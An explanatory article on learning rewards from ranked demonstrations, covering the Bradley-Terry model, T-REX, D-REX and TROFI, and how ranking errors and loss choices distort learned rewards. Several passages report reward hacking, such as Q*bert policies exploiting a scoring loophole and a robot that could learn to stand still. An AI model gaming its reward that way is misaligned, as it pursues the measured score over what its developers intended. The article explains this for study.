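# Who Ranks Demonstrations, and How Ranking Errors Shape Learned Rewards

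## What demonstrations, rankings and reward functions are

Many AI systems learn a task from recordings of people or machines doing it. Each recording is called a demonstration, and it might be a robot arm's path across a kitchen, a play-through of a video game, or a written answer to a question. Demonstrations vary in quality, so developers often rank them from worst to best before training. The judge is whatever produces the ranking, such as a person or a game score. Either a program uses the ranking to work out what to reward, or the developers discard the low-ranked demonstrations and train on the rest. In both cases, the judge's mistakes affect what the system learns.

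### Four recordings of a robot carrying a cup

Suppose a person uses a remote control to steer a robot with a full cup of water in its gripper from a kitchen counter to a table. The person is new to the controls and makes four attempts, none of them good. A judge who wants the floor to stay dry ranks the attempts from A (worst) to D (best).

| Recording | What happened | Time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
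| A | Three spills, then the cup falls | never arrives | −3 |
| B | Arrives after seven spills | 15 seconds | −2 |
| C | Arrives after four spills | 30 seconds | 1 |
| D | Arrives after two spills | 40 seconds | 3 |

At every moment the robot is in some state (where its arm is, where the cup is, how far away the table is) and takes some action, such as moving the gripper forward a little. A policy is the rule that picks the action based on the state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions.

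A reward function gives each state a number. For the cup, a plausible one gives +5 when the cup stands on the table and −1 each time water leaves the cup. The sum of these numbers over a whole recording is its return, shown in the last column of the table. D's return is 5 − 2 = 3, while A never gets the +5 and has a return of −3. Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that early rewards count for more, but the cup example doesn't use one.

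Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The robot acts, the reward function scores what happens, and the training program adjusts the policy to make actions with high returns more likely. Behavior cloning trains the policy to choose the recorded action in each recorded state, so it needs no reward function or trial and error.

### Why rank demonstrations at all

Each of these methods has a weakness that a ranking can help with. Reinforcement learning requires somebody to write the reward function. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that this is hard in practice and that a training process can exploit a badly designed function in unintended ways. Even the simple cup function has this problem. A robot that never leaves the counter scores 0, which is higher than the score of either A or B, so a clumsy robot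 could learn to stand still.

Behavior cloning avoids that problem, but it assumes that the expert acts optimally, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. A perfect clone of recording D spills twice every time. A real clone tends to do worse. Gammelli and colleagues explain that small copying errors lead the robot into states that the recordings never covered, where it has no good action to copy, and the errors compound.

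In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) recorded 12 episodes of mostly poor play in each of eight Atari games and trained a form of behavior cloning on them. The clone scored below the average demonstration in all eight games. In Breakout, the demonstrations averaged 14.5 points, with a best score of 32, and the clone scored 13. This form of cloning learned from the screen alone, without a record of the player's actions, which may account for some of the shortfall.

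Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the demonstrator's goal, working back from behavior to a reward function. Older methods look for a function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, so they reproduce the demonstrator's faults. They also have trouble identifying a single function. Brown and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any set of demonstrations, since it makes all behavior equally good. A single ranked pair rules that function out, because if D is better than C, the function must give D more reward.

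The ranking adds evidence that spills are bad, because C has two extra spills and a lower rank. A reward function that captures this can also score runs that nobody recorded. For example, a delivery with no spills would earn 5, more than any of the four recorded runs.

Rankings are indirect evidence, though, because they give an order without reasons. In the table, the better deliveries are also the slower ones, so a reward function that rewarded slowness would explain the order of B, C and D as well as one that penalized spills. Separating the two explanations would take a fifth recording of a slow delivery that spilled and was ranked near the bottom. According to *SPLASH!* (2025), learning from ranked demonstrations should in theory recover a poor demonstrator's true intentions, but T-REX, the ranking-based method that Brown and colleagues introduced, struggled in long Atari games such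 as Montezuma's Revenge. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses the problem of recovering rewards from imperfect demonstrators, which is still an active area of research.

Rankings are also easier to provide than good demonstrations, which, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes, can take a lot of time and effort. Someone who can't steer the robot can still see which run left more water on the floor. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a similar intuition for language models, that both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

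A judge could instead rate each recording out of five, and some projects collect such ratings, but Lambert reports that common practice is to train on rankings. Some early language-model projects asked people to rate how strongly they preferred one answer over another on an eight-point scale, then used only which answer they preferred for training.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To use a ranking in training, developers usually break it into pairs. Four recordings make six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The standard link between such wins and a numerical score is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If item i has score r(i) and item j has score r(j), the chance that a judge prefers i is

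P(i beats j) = e^r(i) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j)))

where e is about 2.718. Recordings D and C have returns of 3 and 1. Putting those in as scores gives e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. The model therefore predicts that a judge will prefer D 88% of the time and C the other 12%.

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 103 and 101 also give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1, as between B and A, gives 73%, and the gap of 5 between D and B gives more than 99%. The model therefore allows for a judge who makes occasional mistakes, mostly when the scores are close.

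Scores learned from comparisons therefore also have no natural zero, so they can place D above C without showing whether D is good. Lambert makes the same point about text, noting that the preferred answer in a pair is often better than the alternative but still incorrect.

The calculation above derives preferences from scores. Reward learning instead starts with the judge's choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most likely.

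### Two routes from a ranking to a trained system

The reward route first fits a reward function to the ranking, so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher returns, and then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximize those returns. T-REX used this method in games and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became widely known with ChatGPT, does much the same with text. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A policy trained this way can outperform the demonstrations. If the fitted function penalizes spills, training can push the robot towards delivering without spilling anything, even though no recording shows it doing so.

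The copying route does not use a reward function. The developers keep the top-ranked demonstrations, say D and perhaps C, and run behavior cloning on them. Any improvement comes from removing the lower-ranked demonstrations, and the policy can perform only about as well as the best demonstration they kept. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a recent robot example as a baseline. An existing policy attempts a simulated task 30 times and is then trained further on its successful runs.

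Choosing text to train a language model belongs to the copying route, although people in that field rarely describe it that way. The prompt corresponds to the state, and the answer to the recorded actions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen prompts and answers to make each recorded answer as probable as possible. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explicitly describes this as behavior cloning on expert demonstrations. Whoever decides which answers go into the training set has ranked them, even if only into two groups. Quality filters rank web pages in the same way, on a far larger scale, when they select pages for a model's initial training.

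The ranking is easier to see in rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it. The model generates several answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30. A reward model scores them all, and the model is then fine-tuned on only the top-scoring answers. This method also uses a learned reward function, but only to select the answers that the model is trained to imitate.

The developer also has to choose how to select the top answers. In Lambert's worked example, which has five prompts with four answers each, the developer can take the best answer to every prompt or the five best answers overall. The second method selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. The two methods therefore train the model on different answers, even though the scores are the same.

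The two routes are closely related mathematically. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that dropping the bad examples and fine-tuning on the rest is equivalent to imitating each example with a weight equal to its reward, where dropped examples have a weight of 0. Ordinary fine-tuning is the special case in which every kept example has a reward of 1. A keep-or-discard decision is thus a very coarse reward function, because it gives C and D the same reward if both are kept.

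### Judges and their errors

The four broad kinds of judge are outcome measures, experts, crowds and models. For the cup, the outcome measure might be a kitchen scale that weighs the water left on arrival. The expert might be a waiter, the crowd might be twenty paid strangers watching the videos, and the model might be a neural network trained to predict what the waiter or the strangers would say.

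Some rankings don't require anyone to inspect the attempts. Brown and colleagues tried game scores and paid crowds, but they also ranked a learning program's recordings by age, assuming that later attempts were better. A follow-up method called D-REX, which the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* explains alongside T-REX, clones the demonstrator and then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions. It ranks noisier runs lower, which requires no judge, only the assumption that the clone is better than a policy acting at random.

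Any of these can put a pair in the wrong order, which is called a pairwise error. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. If a judge swaps C and D, one of the six pairs is wrong and accuracy is 83%. If the judge swaps A and D instead, five of the six are wrong and accuracy falls to 17%.

The effect of ranking errors depends more on their pattern than one might expect, and less on their number. A random error does not depend on anything in the demonstrations, as when a tired worker clicks the wrong button. Random errors favor no particular feature, so with enough pairs the correct answers outweigh them. A systematic error consistently favors some feature. For example, a judge who likes speed might order the recordings A, D, C, B. Three of the six pairs are then wrong, and in each of them the judge ranked the faster run higher. More rankings from this judge would repeat the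 mistake, and a reward function fitted to them would reward speed.

A judge who flips a coin for every pair also gets three of six wrong on average. Both judges have the same ranking accuracy, but the robot learns to hurry from the other judge's rankings and learns nothing from the coin flips. When judges rank text, their systematic errors can be tied to features such as length, formatting and flattery of the user, all of which Lambert lists among the known biases in preference data.

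Calling a pair wrong means comparing it with a reference ordering that is assumed to be right. In the cup example, that ordering came from the judge who wanted dry floors. In a house with tiled floors and thirsty guests, the judge who preferred speed may have the better ranking. Brown and colleagues counted errors against each game's own score, which few people would dispute as a measure of playing Atari well.

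Other tasks have no objective score. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. No fact settles that question, as one would if he had asked who is president of the United States. He also leaves open whether disagreement between people who label such pairs is noise or a signal. If half of them like short answers and half like long ones, using either half as the reference means counting the other half's honest preferences as systematic error.

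## How a ranking becomes a reward function

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, 2019) is a simple and complete example of the reward route, and newer methods still reuse its main step. Its reward function is a neural network fitted to a ranking of trajectories, which are recordings of states in order. Once the ranking exists, nobody has to write a reward function or judge the policy while it trains.

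### The steps of T-REX

Brown and colleagues wanted demonstrations of varied and mostly poor quality. For each Atari game, they trained a policy on the real score, saved copies of it at intervals, and recorded 12 full games played by these partially trained copies. They ranked the recordings by game score, which gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs.

Sixty-six examples are very few for a neural network that has to learn from screen images, so T-REX cuts the recordings into clips. The program picks two recordings at random, takes a clip of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked recording as the better one. It does this 6,000 times for most games. Nobody watches the clips, so their labels come only from the ranking of the full recordings.

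The network takes four consecutive frames of the game and returns one number, the reward for that moment. Brown and colleagues blacked out the score and remaining lives because the network could otherwise have learned to read the digits. The Bradley-Terry model turns the predicted returns of two clips (the sums of their rewards) into a probability that one ranks above the other, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the labels.

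For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained five such networks on different random clip pairs, rescaled their outputs to a common spread and averaged them. Averaging guards against overfitting because each network, with any quirks it learned from its own sample, contributes only a fifth of the reward. It does not protect against mistakes in the ranking, because all five networks learn from it.

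In the last step, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a new policy to maximize the learned reward. In the Atari games, the policy trained for 50 million frames and never received the real score. The robots' reward also included a small fixed penalty for using force, which on its own did not teach them to move forward.

### The loss on a single pair

Training minimizes a number called the cross-entropy loss. For one pair it is

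loss = −log P(winner beats loser) = log(1 + e^−(J(winner) − J(loser)))

where J is the predicted return and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the network predicts a return of 3 for a clip of recording D, the cup delivery with two spills, and 1 for a clip of recording C, which had four. It then gives D an 88% chance of winning. If the label names D as the winner, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If someone ranked the two recordings the wrong way round, the label names C, to which the network gave a 12% chance, and the loss is about 2.13. A network that gave both clips the same return would have a loss of 0.69 whatever the label.

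Each training step changes the gap between the two predicted returns in proportion to the probability that the network gave to the labeled loser. At this gap, that probability is 0.12 if the label is correct and 0.88 if it is reversed, so a reversed label produces a change about seven times as large.

### Why clip labels are noisy

Even a perfect ranking produces some wrong clip labels. Suppose the program cuts C and D into ten-second clips. C's three clips contain 0, 2 and 2 spills, and D's four clips contain 1, 1, 0 and 0. Pairing each clip of C with each clip of D gives 12 pairs, and T-REX labels D's clip as better in all of them. Counting only spills, D's clip is better in eight pairs, equal in two and worse in two.

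Brown and colleagues accepted this noise in exchange for more training examples. Most of it should average out, because a better recording usually has more good stretches. The choice of clips can make the noise worse, though. In the Atari games they required the winner's clip to start at the same point as the loser's or later, and this worked better than choosing clips freely. They suggest this is because the rule never matches the late part of a bad game against the opening of a good one, and because it encourages a reward that rises as the player progresses. The rule also builds in an assumption that later is better. That suits Breakout, where the player gradually knocks out a wall of bricks, but may suit other games less well.

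In the driving game Enduro, policies trained on rewards learned from short clips scored no points. Brown and colleagues switched to whole recordings for that game, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

Cutting recordings into clips also multiplies the judge's mistakes. With 6,000 clip pairs drawn from 66 pairs of recordings, each judgment supplies the labels for about 90 clip pairs. If the judgment is wrong, those labels tend to be wrong too, and more clips can't cancel out the errors because they aren't independent.

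### Results with correct rankings

T-REX achieved a higher true game score than the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and more than doubled that score in four.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 |
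| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 |

These figures are somewhat flattering, as each is the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 games.

In Breakout, the method worked as intended. The learned reward was lowest on a screen with every brick in place and high on one with many bricks gone, and it kept rising for games far better than any in the training set. Similarly, among the Space Invaders screens that Brown and colleagues checked, the network gave its highest reward to one with every alien dead, although no demonstration had got that far.

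In Pong, T-REX improved on the best demonstration but still lost on average. Its reward function favored long, close games. Better players in the demonstrations probably kept the ball in play for longer, so favoring long games would have fit the ranking. As with slowness in the cup recordings, the ranking was correct but didn't separate the goal from something that happened to accompany it.

T-REX scored 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. The player must find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and killing enemies. When Brown and colleagues used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by score, T-REX failed in two more maze games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. It beat the best human recording in the other three games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 against 4,210.

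A high final score doesn't prove that the learned reward function is right. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the real score poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as high as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appears in none of the demonstrations.

Results for the simulated robots were also mixed. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, T-REX used demonstrations that covered at most 12.5 units of distance and produced a policy that covered 46.9. A policy trained on the true reward covered 199. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the better of two sets of demonstrations included one that covered 54.6 units, but T-REX's policy covered only 7.3.

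T-REX needed few preference labels, at most 66 per game. An earlier system that combined demonstrations with questions asked during training used about 3,400 per game and beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. The comparison is uneven because that system's demonstrations were on average 38 times better, and so harder to beat.

### How each pair narrows the possible rewards

Only 66 comparisons can be enough to determine a reward function. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) explain this geometrically in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, the paper that introduced D-REX. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so learning it means finding the weights.

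For the cup, take two features. Let s be the reward for each spill and t the reward for each second that passes. Recordings B, C and D all reach the table, so the reward for arriving cancels out. D has two spills in 40 seconds and C has four in 30, so ranking D above C requires

2s + 40t > 4s + 30t, which simplifies to s < 5t.

Every possible reward function is a point on a plane with s and t as its axes. The line s = 5t cuts the plane in half, and the comparison rules out every reward function on one side. With more features, the plane becomes a higher-dimensional space, but each ranked pair still cuts it in half.

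The true reward in this example (s = −1, t = 0) satisfies s < 5t, but so does the reward for slowness (s = 0, t = 1). Adding recording B doesn't rule out any more rewards. B has seven spills in 15 seconds, so ranking C above B gives 4s + 30t > 7s + 15t, which again simplifies to s < 5t. All three pairs among B, C and D give this same inequality.

A different kind of recording does help. Suppose a fifth run, E, has eight spills in 45 seconds and the judge ranks it below B. That requires 7s + 15t > 8s + 45t, or s < −30t. Rewarding slowness no longer fits, and s must be negative whatever the value of t, so every remaining reward function penalizes spills.

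If the cuts fall at random, they narrow the possibilities very quickly. Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that removing x% of the wrong reward functions takes, on average,

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random cuts. For 99% this comes to 6.6, so about seven cuts are enough, and ten remove 99.9%. The reasoning is that each random cut removes about half of the wrong functions that remain, so k cuts leave a fraction of 1/2^k.

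The proof also assumes that there are a great many possible cuts, that the wrong functions are spread evenly among them, and that only a small share of all functions agrees with every correct comparison. The paper calls truly random cuts infeasible in practice, and real demonstrations resemble each other, as B, C and D do. A ranking also contains less information than its number of pairs suggests. If the weights put the second recording above the first and the third above the second, they must also put the third above the first. A full ranking of 12 recordings therefore makes at most 11 separate cuts, and the other 55 pairs follow from those. T-REX departs further from the theory because its network learns the features as well as the weights.

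The same paper gives a condition that guarantees the trained policy will beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible return by more than the sum of two terms. The first measures how differently the trained policy and the best policy behave. The second is 2e / (1 − γ), where e is the largest error in the reward of any state and γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.99, an e of 0.01 makes the second term 2 units of return. The condition is a worst case, but it helps explain why poor demonstrations suit the method. The further the demonstrator is from the best possible return, the larger the reward errors can be without breaking the guarantee.

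### What a wrong cut does

The halving argument requires every comparison to be correct. Suppose the judge mistakenly ranks C above D. The cut now keeps the points where s > 5t, which excludes the true reward (s = −1, t = 0), and no later comparison can bring it back. In this example, the correct ranking of C over B then removes all the remaining points, so no reward function fits. With more varied recordings, some functions would usually survive, but all of them would be wrong.

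The risk of ruling out the true reward grows with every comparison. If each of seven comparisons has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the true reward has only about a 70% chance of not being ruled out.

The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this because it never rules out any reward function. A wrong label makes the true reward function look less likely, but correct labels can make up for it. If one of ten similar pairs is mislabeled, a reward function that puts a gap of 2 in the right direction on every pair has a total loss of 9 × 0.13 + 2.13, or about 3.3. A function that reverses every gap to fit the bad label has a loss of 19.3, and one that gives no reward to anything has a loss of 6.9, so minimizing the loss favors the correct function.

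This tolerance has limits. When the gap is large, the loss from a reversed label is about equal to it, so a mistake about two very different recordings can outweigh many correct labels on close ones. A flexible network may also fit a wrong label by relying on an incidental detail of the recording.

A very low loss can therefore mean that the reward function has learned the judge's mistakes. With the pairwise loss, each pair that the function orders differently from the ranking adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the total. If the total is below log 2, the function must agree with the ranking on every pair, including any the judge got wrong. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) prove that a low enough loss guarantees this agreement for a family of losses that includes the pairwise one. (This is Jason Brown, not the Daniel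 Brown of T-REX.)

### How correct comparisons can still give a bad reward

The 2026 paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* constructs a case in which the T-REX loss picks a terrible reward function even though every comparison is correct.

The case has one state and three actions, called best, middling and worst. The true reward is 1 for the best action and 0 for the others. Of the four demonstrators, one always takes the best action and one always takes the worst. The other two behave identically, taking the middling action nearly every time and the best action at most about 5% of the time, a limit the proof requires. The ranking contains three comparisons, each placing one of the other demonstrators above the worst one, so the best demonstrator is never compared with a middling one. The learned rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

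Under these conditions, the reward function with the lowest loss gives the middling action a reward of 1 and the best action 0. If the middling demonstrators take the best action 5% of the time, the true reward function explains the best demonstrator's win well but gives the middling ones almost no lead over the worst, for a total loss of 1.65. Moving all the reward to the middling action explains the two middling wins well and the best demonstrator's win poorly, and the loss falls to 1.35. The total reward is fixed, so giving more to one action leaves less for the others, and two of the three comparisons favor the middling action.

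The example is narrow because T-REX, as Brown and colleagues ran it, had no fixed total of reward to share out, and a full ranking would have included the missing comparison. Adding a single comparison that ranks the best demonstrator above a middling one fixes the example, because the same loss then gives the best action about 94% of the reward. The paper's own method recovers the right answer from the original data, but it also uses an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. That limit is zero for the best demonstrator, which identifies its behavior as optimal.

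In practice, it matters which pairs the judge compares. Judges can easily tell good demonstrations from terrible ones, and a data set full of such pairs can be ranked perfectly and still contain no information about what separates good from excellent.

Brown, Ek and Mullins describe the opposite gap, at the bottom of the scale. Suppose a trained system starts out doing A, and the developer provides demonstrations of B, which is better, and C, which is better still. A reward function can rank C above B by giving B a very low reward, possibly lower than A's. If the system can only reach C by way of B, it may never leave A. Their method, LEOPARD, also ranks the demonstrations above the system's current behavior, which supplies the missing comparison between A and B.

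How a developer writes that extra comparison into the loss affects the learned rewards. One natural choice is to pool the demonstrations with the system's own attempts and maximize the chance that a judge picking from the pool would choose any one of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues found that training then raises each demonstration's predicted return in proportion to its current chance of being chosen under the model. If an untrained network predicts a return of 1 for one demonstration and 0 for another, their relative chances are 73% and 27%. The first return therefore rises almost three times as fast, which widens the gap and reinforces whatever order the random starting weights produced.

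The T-REX loss has the opposite tendency. If the ranking puts the second demonstration on top, the strength of the correction is 0.73, and it shrinks as the model's rewards come to match the ranking. Lock-in is therefore a fault of the pooled loss, not of T-REX. Brown and colleagues derived lock-in from the mathematics of the loss, but did not demonstrate it by tracking a model's rankings during training. LEOPARD avoids lock-in by treating each demonstration as a separate choice against only the items ranked below it.

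### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

T-REX needs a game or simulator in which the new policy can practice, but many developers have only recordings. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for that case. Most of the researchers work at the game company Electronic Arts, which has plenty of player data but no reward function for, say, a convincing computer-controlled character.

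TROFI starts with a large set of recordings and ranks a sample of them. It trains a T-REX reward network on the sample, then uses the network to assign a reward to every step of every recording, including the unranked ones. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3+BC, then trains a policy on the labeled data, with no new attempts at the task. TD3+BC favors actions expected to lead to high future reward but penalizes the policy for straying from the recorded actions, because it cannot test what unrecorded ones would do.

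Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots and one set from a 3D game. They computed the rankings from the true reward instead of using human judges. They compared TROFI with behavior cloning and with the same offline algorithm given the true reward, a constant reward or random numbers. The table shows normalized scores for five of the sets, whose names give the robot and the quality of the recordings.

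| Recordings | Behavior cloning | Constant reward | Random reward | True reward | TROFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 30.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 | 59.3 | 80.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 111.5 | 95.1 | 14.1 | 110.2 | 111.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.6 | 40.0 | 12.4 | 88.9 | 92.5 |
| Walker2D, medium replay | 8.3 | 25.7 | 12.6 | 78.1 | 52.7 |
| 3D game | 33.8 | 33.1 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 34.5 |

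Over all 13 sets, TROFI totaled 1,052, against 1,026 for the true reward and 616 for behavior cloning. This is odd, because TROFI's reward is a learned imitation of the true one. TROFI came out ahead partly because its figures use whichever sample size worked best on each set. On medium HalfCheetah recordings, for example, TROFI scored 55.1 with 5% of the recordings ranked but 43.2 with all of them ranked, while the true reward scored 48.2.

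Sestini and colleagues also found that the learned reward was sometimes easier to train on. Offline training has to estimate the future reward of each action, and when TROFI won, these estimates tracked the actual totals more closely. Training on the true reward also produced better scores once they rescaled it to resemble the learned one. A win on these tests therefore doesn't mean that the learned reward was closer to the real goal.

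TROFI needed few ranked recordings. For the Hopper robot, it still scored 74.0 on the medium set with only ten ranked, or 5% of the recordings. It did poorly on a group of tasks for a simulated robot hand, totaling 128 against 707 for behavior cloning. Training with the true reward totaled only 124 on those tasks, so the poor result came from the offline training, not the ranking.

A policy trained offline can also score well with a bad reward function. In the 3D game, a constant reward, which contains no information, scored within two points of the true reward, because the penalty for straying keeps the policy close to recordings that were already fairly good. When Sestini and colleagues randomly moved 20% of the ranked recordings out of place, the game score fell from 34.5 to 33.8, but an uninformative ranking might have done nearly as well. Their test on the HalfCheetah set in the table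 is more informative, because a constant reward scored only 40 there. The same disturbance to the ranking lowered TROFI's score from 92.5 to 90.0.

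## Ranking by measured outcomes

Ranking demonstrations by a measured outcome takes the least effort. A program reads one number off each recording, such as a game score or the distance a robot covered, and sorts the recordings by it. The same recording always gets the same number, so the ranking doesn't depend on anyone's tiredness or mood. But a recording can score higher without being closer to what the developer wanted. If a task has no usable number, developers sometimes rank by something that usually correlates with quality, such as the order in which a learner made its attempts.

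### Scores and success checks

The designers of an Atari game chose its scoring rules, which count points however the player earns them. In Q*bert, policies trained with T-REX and D-REX both reached huge scores by repeating a trick. Brown and colleagues call the D-REX policy's trick a known loophole that allows nearly infinite points. A ranking by score would put such a run above any ordinary game.

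The measure researchers chose for simulated robots is mainly forward progress, and it doesn't include how the robot moves. In the worst set of HalfCheetah recordings, the robot crawls, and Brown and colleagues found that T-REX learned a faster crawl from them. That was a large improvement in distance, but it might not be an improvement to someone who wanted the robot to run upright.

A score can also measure something simpler than it appears to. The standard simulator for Hopper, a one-legged robot, ends the run when the robot falls. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) point out in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that the total reward is then almost a linear function of how long the run lasted. A reward function that gave +1 at every time step would rank the runs nearly perfectly despite containing nothing about hopping.

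Luck affects scores too. The Space Invaders demonstrations for D-REX all came from one partly trained policy, so the gap between their average score of 538.5 and their best score of 930 reflects chance, not skill. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the ranking. The policy does kill more aliens in a lucky run, so a reward function fitted to that run can still correctly reward killing aliens. But behavior cloning on it copies actions that were no better than those in the other runs.

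A success check is coarser than a score. Suppose the developer of the cup-carrying robot checks only whether the cup reached the table. Recordings B, C and D pass and A fails. This orders three of the six pairs correctly and leaves the other three tied. The check doesn't measure side effects, so a delivery with seven spills ranks the same as one with two.

### Later attempts as better attempts

Demonstrations recorded during a learner's training can be ranked by time instead of by measured outcome, which requires no scores when ranking. In 2019, Brown and colleagues recorded three simulated robots after every five steps of training and gave T-REX the recordings in the order they were made. The table compares the resulting policies with policies trained on the true ranking. All figures are distances, and higher stages contain better recordings.

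| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Time order did better than the true ranking in four cases and worse in four. Its better result in HalfCheetah stage 3 is weak evidence, because the standard deviation over 25 test runs was 57.4, compared with 3.8 for the true ranking. In Hopper stage 1, the agent trained with time order traveled about 30% less far than the one trained with the true ranking, but still almost three times as far as the best demonstration. Both rankings failed in Ant stage 2, so ranking errors can't have been the main problem there.

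These results probably overstate how well time order works as a ranking. The learner improved because a reinforcement learning algorithm was training it on the true reward, so the order of its recordings reflected a reward that someone had already written. The recordings for each stage were also chosen using their true returns.

A person practicing without a score may improve less steadily. Suppose the four cup deliveries came from someone who grew impatient and made them in the order D, C, B, A. Ranking them in time order would then get all six pairs wrong. Even when practice helps, speed may change along with skill, which leaves the same ambiguity as the slow cup deliveries.

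### Added noise as the judge

D-REX replaces the calendar with deliberate damage. It starts from unranked demonstrations and makes its own ranked ones:

1. Behavior cloning trains a policy on the demonstrations.
2. The developer picks several noise levels between 0 and 1. At level ε, the program takes a random action with probability ε and the clone's action otherwise.
3. The program records several runs at each level.
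4. It labels each run as better than every run with more noise, and treats runs at the same level as equal.
5. The remaining steps are those of T-REX, with these labels as the ranking.

For the robots, Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels with five runs each, which gives 4,750 labeled pairs. For Atari, they used five noise levels with 20 runs each, which gives 4,000 pairs, compared with 66 for T-REX.

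A simple calculation shows why more noise should mean worse play. If the clone picks the best action with probability β, the expected share of suboptimal actions at noise level ε is about

1 − β(1 − ε).

A clone that is right 60% of the time makes suboptimal choices 40% of the time with no noise, 70% at a noise level of 0.5 and 100% at a level of 1. These figures assume that each state has one best action among many and that the clone is equally reliable everywhere, and they leave out how one mistake leads to another. When Brown and colleagues tested the idea on two robots and seven Atari games, average returns fell almost steadily as they added noise. Individual runs vary around those averages, so some of the automatic labels will be wrong.

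The noise level measures how closely a run follows the clone, and therefore the demonstrator. Adding noise weakens the demonstrator's bad habits as well as the good ones. If the person carrying the cup always stopped halfway for no reason, the least noisy runs would stop there most often, and the fitted function might reward stopping.

D-REX nevertheless beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored 7,220 in Beam Rider, against 2,216 for the best demonstration, and its return in HalfCheetah was 973 against 188. These are the best of three training runs, and some results varied a lot. Hopper's average return of 2,072 had a standard deviation of 1,574. The exception was Pong, where the demonstrations averaged 3.7, the clone 8.6 and the D-REX policy −9.5. Pong was also the only game in which D-REX failed to outdo a policy trained with a reward of +1 at every timestep.

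### The equal-spacing problem

Noise levels are numbers, but D-REX uses only their order. Chen and colleagues show what this does to the learned returns. Take three runs with increasing noise and returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the loss is lowest when

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2.

Only two of the three comparisons involve r₂. Raising r₂ makes its win over r₃ more likely under the model but its loss to r₁ less likely, and these effects balance when r₂ is exactly halfway between r₁ and r₃.

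If the cleanest run has a return of 4 and a completely random one has 0, the loss is lowest when a run ranked between them has a return of 2, whether that run had 50% noise or 1%. A run with 1% noise should have a return close to the cleanest run's, say 3.9, but that return raises the combined loss on its comparisons with the other two runs from 0.25 to 0.66.

The theorem assumes that training can set each return freely. In practice, one network scores every run, and a run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a clean one, so the network can't easily give them very different returns. D-REX also used roughly even noise levels. But equal increases in noise don't lower performance by equal amounts, which is the more practical objection.

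Chen and colleagues measured the decline across noise levels in five Atari games and five robot tasks, with policies from three learning algorithms. A sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) fit the decline with an average R-squared of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. Part of that gap arises because the sigmoid is flexible, with four adjustable parameters, and the Atari data covered only five noise levels.

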